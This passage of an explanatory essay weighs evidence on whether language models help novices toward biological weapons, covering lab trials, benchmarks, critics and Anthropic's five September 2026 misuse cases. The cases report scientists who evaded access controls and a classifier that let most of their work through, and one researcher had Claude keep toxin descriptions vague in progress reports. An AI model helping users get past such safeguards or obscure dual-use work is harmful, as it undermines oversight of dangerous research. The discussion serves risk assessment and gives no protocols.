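Only nine of the 153 people finished, which is too few to establish much about whether LLMs help. If two more people with LLMs had finished and two fewer without them, the count would have been six against three, and LLMs would have seemed to double the success rate. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with LLMs cutting the success rate to about a quarter, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

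The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, and chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with LLMs. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, some experts in biosecurity or virology and others forecasters with strong records, to predict the results. The respondents expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to detect one is weak evidence that LLMs had no such effect.

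Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that LLMs raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. The researchers added this analysis after the main results proved inconclusive, so it deserves less trust than a measure chosen in advance. It also estimates the effect on an average task, not on a whole project.

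On this estimate, mid-2025 models might have doubled a novice's success at a typical task, but they probably did not triple it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes, with some confidence, that there was no large effect, and reports signs of modest help.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Some people thought the trial confirmed that a lack of tacit knowledge keeps novices from succeeding. Others thought the models were not good enough yet. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out why novices had not benefited. They focused on DNA assembly, where participants had to choose the right materials by analysing sequences on a computer before doing anything by hand.

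The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56.

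That figure may overstate the participants' laboratory skills, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more able in other ways. Still, many failed because of a choice that required no manual skill, and the LLMs had often advised them badly. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but better advice on choosing materials would remove only one of the obstacles.

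The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. It simplified some tasks, and participants did not have to combine them into a complete project. They finished with a harmless virus and did not have to produce a dangerous one in quantity or spread it. Other conditions made the trial harder than real life. Participants could not study the techniques at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, all of which an attacker could do. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

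### The same generation of models at the computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found a much larger effect. Novices worked on difficult biology problems entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. Participants with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

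The study used eight sets of problems. Four had scores from experts working without LLMs, and the novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of those four. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some of the novices also had experience testing language models, which the general public lacks.

The underlying scores are less impressive than the multiplier. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports accuracy of about 5% without LLMs and 17% with them, so novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong. LLMs working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices ignored good answers or didn't ask for them.

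Both studies used models from the first half of 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, so better models cannot explain the gap between their results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That probably explains part of the gap, but the notebooks from the Active Site trial show that LLMs also gave bad advice on a problem that people could have solved entirely at a computer. How much a model helps also seems to depend on the particular problem and on how well the user describes it.

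### Models released in 2026

Models have continued to improve on biology tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that writes many of these tests, combines scores from several of them into one index. In SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the index rises clearly across successive generations of frontier models. Some newer models score below their predecessors, but only because their developers added safeguards that make the models refuse risky questions.

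Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now score well too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's first such model, Beam, with 12 others. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%, and a score of 31% beats the typical expert. In a separate test, ten of the 13 refused at most 36% of the high-risk requests.

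Reflection also ran a small trial with people, with very different results. Twenty people without scientific backgrounds had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a virus that could serve as a weapon. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. An expert marked the plans against 14 requirements. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

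Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial cannot establish this because it had no group using only the internet. It shows that most people with little scientific education made no progress in five hours, even with models that outscore experts on tests. The person who scored 56 matters more to Amodei's argument, which concerns rare individuals rather than average ones. Nobody tested that person's plan in a laboratory, so its score does not show that it would have worked. A trial with ten people per model also gives almost no information about how common such individuals are.

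A model would have to judge well what to try next to guide a novice for weeks, as Amodei fears. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this skill on 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. It gave each model the evidence available at the time and compared the model's choice with the laboratory's. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Unlike an expert, a novice probably could not supply such a hint.

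None of this replaces a laboratory trial with current models. Reflection writes that its laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, are at an early stage. Time is a bigger problem for such trials than cost. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of one leading set of biology test questions. But the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and its results appeared six months after the last session, when AI companies had already released newer models.

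## Why do critics call the evidence thin, and how strong are the replies?

When Amodei first warned the Senate, nobody had published a controlled trial of novices using LLMs. The senators had to take Anthropic's word for what its models could do, and this was the critics' first objection.

### Findings that outsiders could not check

A policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release with open weights. In the autumn of 2023, a blogger writing as 1a3orn checked all the paper's citations on biological risk and concluded, in *Propaganda or Science*, that they offered "an illusion of evidence".

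In the essay, 1a3orn sets two conditions for taking such a claim seriously. An LLM must offer information that people can't easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos, and the lack of that information must be a large part of what stops people from making weapons. 1a3orn compares this with atomic bombs, where the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks.

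1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best of a weak set of evidence. Anthropic had said that specialists spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. It concluded that models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology compared with the internet alone, though the effect was probably still small. 1a3orn asked what "small" meant, whether a few textbooks would have helped as much, and whether the specialists had also spent 150 hours searching the internet. Amodei's testimony repeated the conclusion without answering these questions.

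The best reply came from a SecureBio employee, who wrote in the discussion beneath *Propaganda or Science* that people who work on biological risk often have evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, such as a realistic way for a non-expert to make a pandemic virus. The employee admitted that when an example is secret, nobody can correct a person who has misread it. Someone who appears to be 1a3orn accepted most of this, but argued that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secret evidence must be "absolutely above reproach". It should publish as much of its reasoning as it can, and pay trusted opponents to examine the rest.

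The danger of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold test questions and answers, but not the size of a control group or the way the examiners marked. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' safety reports with a list of 23 things they ought to disclose about each test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered at most 11 of the 23 for any one test, even counting partial disclosure. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro covered at most 5 of the 19 that applied. At least one company disclosed something on 16 of the 23 items, so the others probably could have too.

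Anthropic has become more open since 2023. It published the scores from its planning trial and helped pay for Active Site's laboratory trial. But Amodei still sometimes cites results that listeners can't assess. When he told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had done worst on Anthropic's biological weapons tests, he gave no scores. Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* quotes his complaint that the model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". A lack of blocks doesn't establish that the model's answers were correct or would have helped anyone make a weapon.

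### Do the tests measure the danger?

Even a fully published test may measure the wrong thing. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025, first posted in December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the research and found it immature, often speculative and weak in its methods. They thought the available studies suggested no immediate risk from the models of the time. They asked researchers to specify how a model would help someone cause physical harm, then test that with proper controls under realistic conditions. They also warned governments against mandating tests that lack this rigour, which complicates Amodei's call for compulsory testing.

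The critics' reassurance was soon out of date. By April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its own assessment, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. But the critics' request for better experiments still looks sound. The Active Site trial met much of that request, and its result was far less dramatic than those of tests on paper or at a computer.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined the tests behind such decisions three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4. Ho and Berg found that models soon reach the top scores on most public question sets, which are then no longer useful for distinguishing safer models from more dangerous ones. They preferred a virology test aimed at tacit knowledge, but concluded that existing tests still did not fully address the strongest sceptics' objections.

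They were also puzzled by Anthropic's planning trial. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* recounts that they could not tell where the company's thresholds for uplift came from. Opus 4's result seemed worrying mainly because it was close to the lower threshold of 2.8, but that closeness means little if nobody can explain why the threshold was set there.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that most of his critics' objections come from failing to appreciate how fast the technology is improving. In his account, sceptics said in 2023 that all the necessary information was already on Google, and when that could no longer be defended they "retreated" to saying that LLMs couldn't help with the whole process.

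Some sceptics may have done that, but 1a3orn raised both objections together in 2023. Peppin and colleagues, and Ho and Berg, object instead that the tests can't show how much models help. Faster progress doesn't answer that objection. Amodei also writes that by the end of 2023 LLMs were "clearly" going beyond Google for some steps. The RAND and OpenAI trials published soon afterwards did not support this, though they could have missed an advantage at a few steps.

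Amodei is right that anyone who relies on the weakness of current models will have to keep revising the argument. In the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, one supporter of open models conceded that it is "ultimately a losing argument" because AI helps with more and more things. But this commenter wanted evidence that AI helps with weapons more than it helps with everything else, since paper and electric light would help a weapon-maker too. Another commenter replied that the comparison should be between attackers and defenders. Amodei's case is stronger on that comparison because attackers have the advantage in biology.

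### The long record of few deaths

Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, doubts the alarm on historical grounds. He quotes the science writer Carl Zimmer's observation that, as far as the public knows, biological weapons have caused very few deaths since the Second World War. The Global Terrorism Database lists 36 biological attacks over 50 years, among almost 210,000 attacks of all kinds, and those 36 killed about nine people. Honigsbaum adds that turning a virus design into a weapon would take at least an advanced secure laboratory and people willing to do the dangerous work.

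He also points out that new technologies have prompted apocalyptic fears before. Bill Joy's essay, for example, warned of mass destruction through biology, but 26 years later nobody has used biology to cause the destruction Joy feared.

The obvious reply is that the record comes from a period when such weapons were hard to make, and Amodei claims that AI will make them easier. A second reply is that a quiet record doesn't rule out a serious risk. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing open models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year on average. Nearly all of that comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by the essay's count killed about 30 million. Those figures imply roughly one such pandemic every 300 years. Even if the world had faced that risk for the past 50 years, it would have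 had about an 85% chance of seeing none.

So the record is compatible with a risk large enough to justify expensive precautions. But it provides no evidence for the figure of 100,000, which, as the essay admits, depends heavily on the number of even slightly competent bioterrorists. Honigsbaum does not claim the record settles the matter. He thinks the risks are real, though people may exaggerate them, and says he is in no position to judge Amodei's prophecies.

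### Who gains from the warning?

Anthropic sells closed models, runs many of the tests it cites and proposes laws that would bind its rivals. Amodei acknowledges that critics have called his warnings hype and an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself.

The critics disagree about what the company wants. Honigsbaum quotes the virologist Angela Rasmussen, who accuses "AI people" of trying to evade regulation by frightening the public with imaginary weapons so that nobody examines the safety of their products. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), asks whether that month's wider alarm about AI was a ploy to raise a company's value before a share sale, or a distraction from its wealth and use of natural resources. She doesn't know, but guesses the truth is "somewhere in the middle".

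Rasmussen's charge doesn't fit Amodei well, because Amodei had called for binding regulation three months earlier. The suspicion that he wants regulation because it would help Anthropic is harder to dismiss. Strict rules on biological safeguards would hurt open models most, because their developers can't filter answers once people have downloaded the model. Chinese commentators saw his DeepSeek remark as self-interested. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translates one who warned against using AI safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony", and another who complained of double standards, noting that Amodei had also called for American export controls against China's AI sector.

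In Anthropic's defence, it has acted on its warnings at its own expense. It pays for classifiers that no law requires, turns away some legitimate biologists, and has promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. This is some evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic still has a conflict of interest, because a law that made every competitor pay for the same safeguards would also end its competitive disadvantage.

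The critics also have interests at stake. Nick Frosst, one of Peppin's co-authors, co-founded Cohere, which sells LLMs and releases some of them for download. Virologists work in a field where the American government has been tightening its rules on dangerous experiments. Motives are a poor guide to who is right, and independent evidence is scarce. Even the Active Site trial had Anthropic's support, although its main result did not support Anthropic's case.

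### The five cases of September 2026

The five cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) come from real users, not from tests. As far as the company knew, no other firm had disclosed evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform.

| Subject of the research | Help from Claude | Effect of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Later edited research texts | Blocked the original requests for help with a grant application |
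| Bird flu | Helped plan studies and analyse data for weeks | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | Drafted a grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms | Helped build a collection of toxins and a design tool | Let most of the work through |
| Bacterial toxins and viral proteins | Helped with redesign and progress reports | Let most of the work through |

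The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic says it is not claiming they intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries. They had used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, and the company closed their accounts. In the first case, the people who had arranged access returned within days.

Some details looked suspicious. The first two projects involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, and the first was planned for a military institute. In the last case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports. But each project had a plausible medical or scientific use. The venom work, for instance, was meant to produce painkillers and antidepressants.

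Anthropic could not determine whether any of the research belonged to a weapons programme, and Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the evidence in the report. He would want to know about the researchers' earlier publications, funding and institutions, and whether their country had an active weapons programme. He said that all the pathogens were existing public health threats and that the American military studies such diseases too. Hiding one's location might indicate secret weapons work, or that a scientist wanted the best available tool.

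Anthropic replies that sophisticated weapons programmes disguise their work as ordinary science, and that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme did not know its real purpose. This is a good reason not to assume that work is innocent because it looks innocent. But honest research and a well-disguised weapons programme would look the same in a chat log, so we can't tell from these cases which explanation is right.

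Some journalists claimed more than Anthropic did. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI fears hasten calls for regulation*, wrote that Anthropic had admitted that "threat actors" used its models to try to develop biological weapons. Gounder's subtitle credits Anthropic with blocking "five concerning chats", although Anthropic's classifier let through most of the work in three of the cases. Honigsbaum reports that the virologist Kristian Andersen thought many of the examples were "just basic research" with frightening names. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, called chatbots' current effect on biological risk "modest".

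The cases involve trained scientists with laboratories, while Amodei mainly fears loners, so they provide almost no evidence about uplift for novices. They are relevant to his secondary worry, that AI could help experts do more damage. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this about its latest models. It built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so expert work on new toxins passed through by design. The company now wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

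Anthropic claims less in the report than the reaction to it suggests. It presents the cases as evidence of dual-use research by state-linked scientists who routinely evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats" from Claude. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Specialists who are more worried

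Other specialists think the critics are not worried enough. According to Gounder, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases. He was more troubled that the company had done so voluntarily, because no American policy requires anyone to assess models for biological risks.

Many national security experts share his concern. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 of them, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. The figure doesn't separate those who thought AI had already raised the risk from those who expected it to. It also measures opinion, and the experts had the same incomplete evidence as everyone else.

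The most striking new evidence came in September 2025, when scientists reported that they had used an AI model to design complete genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria, and had then built them in a laboratory. Many worked, and some outperformed existing viruses. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that this refutes the comforting saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist.

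The experiment showed that AI can design a working virus that has never existed in nature, but not that it can design one that spreads among people. That is a much harder problem, and nobody could safely test it in the same way. The experiment was also run by experts rather than novices. They used a specialised model, not a chatbot, and chose, built and tested the results themselves. It is therefore weak evidence about a loner with an LLM, but considerably stronger evidence about what a well-equipped state might eventually do.

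That division may not last. Moulange expects that people will soon ask AI agents biological questions, and that the agents will run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. A novice could then use software that now requires an expert, though someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates that AI-enabled weapons work. This is the best answer to critics who want proof first, because the most convincing proof would be an attack. The argument justifies cheap, broadly useful measures, such as screening DNA orders, more easily than restrictions on models, which cost more and whose benefit depends on how much the models help attackers, which is disputed.

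### Did the 2023 forecast come true?

The period that Amodei named to the Senate, two to three years ahead, ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

At the start of the period, AI had not supplied "all the missing pieces" of a biological attack. In the Active Site trial that summer, few novices finished the core tasks, even with models that had no classifiers. In January 2026, halfway through, Amodei wrote that LLMs were "approaching (or may already have reached)" the knowledge needed for the whole process. In June, with a month left, he still wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" those of cyberattacks. By his own account, the danger he had described was close but had not clearly arrived.

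This doesn't prove him wrong, because he forecast a substantial risk, and a substantial risk may not materialise. Nobody has published a large laboratory trial of novices using the models of mid-2026, so those models may already be able to supply the missing pieces without anyone having measured it. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected such risks in two to three years "rather than five or more". If they arrive in 2027, Amodei's forecast will have been about a year early, and closer than that of anyone who thought they were decades away. We can't judge the forecast more firmly without knowing how likely he thought the outcome was, and he never gave the senators a number.
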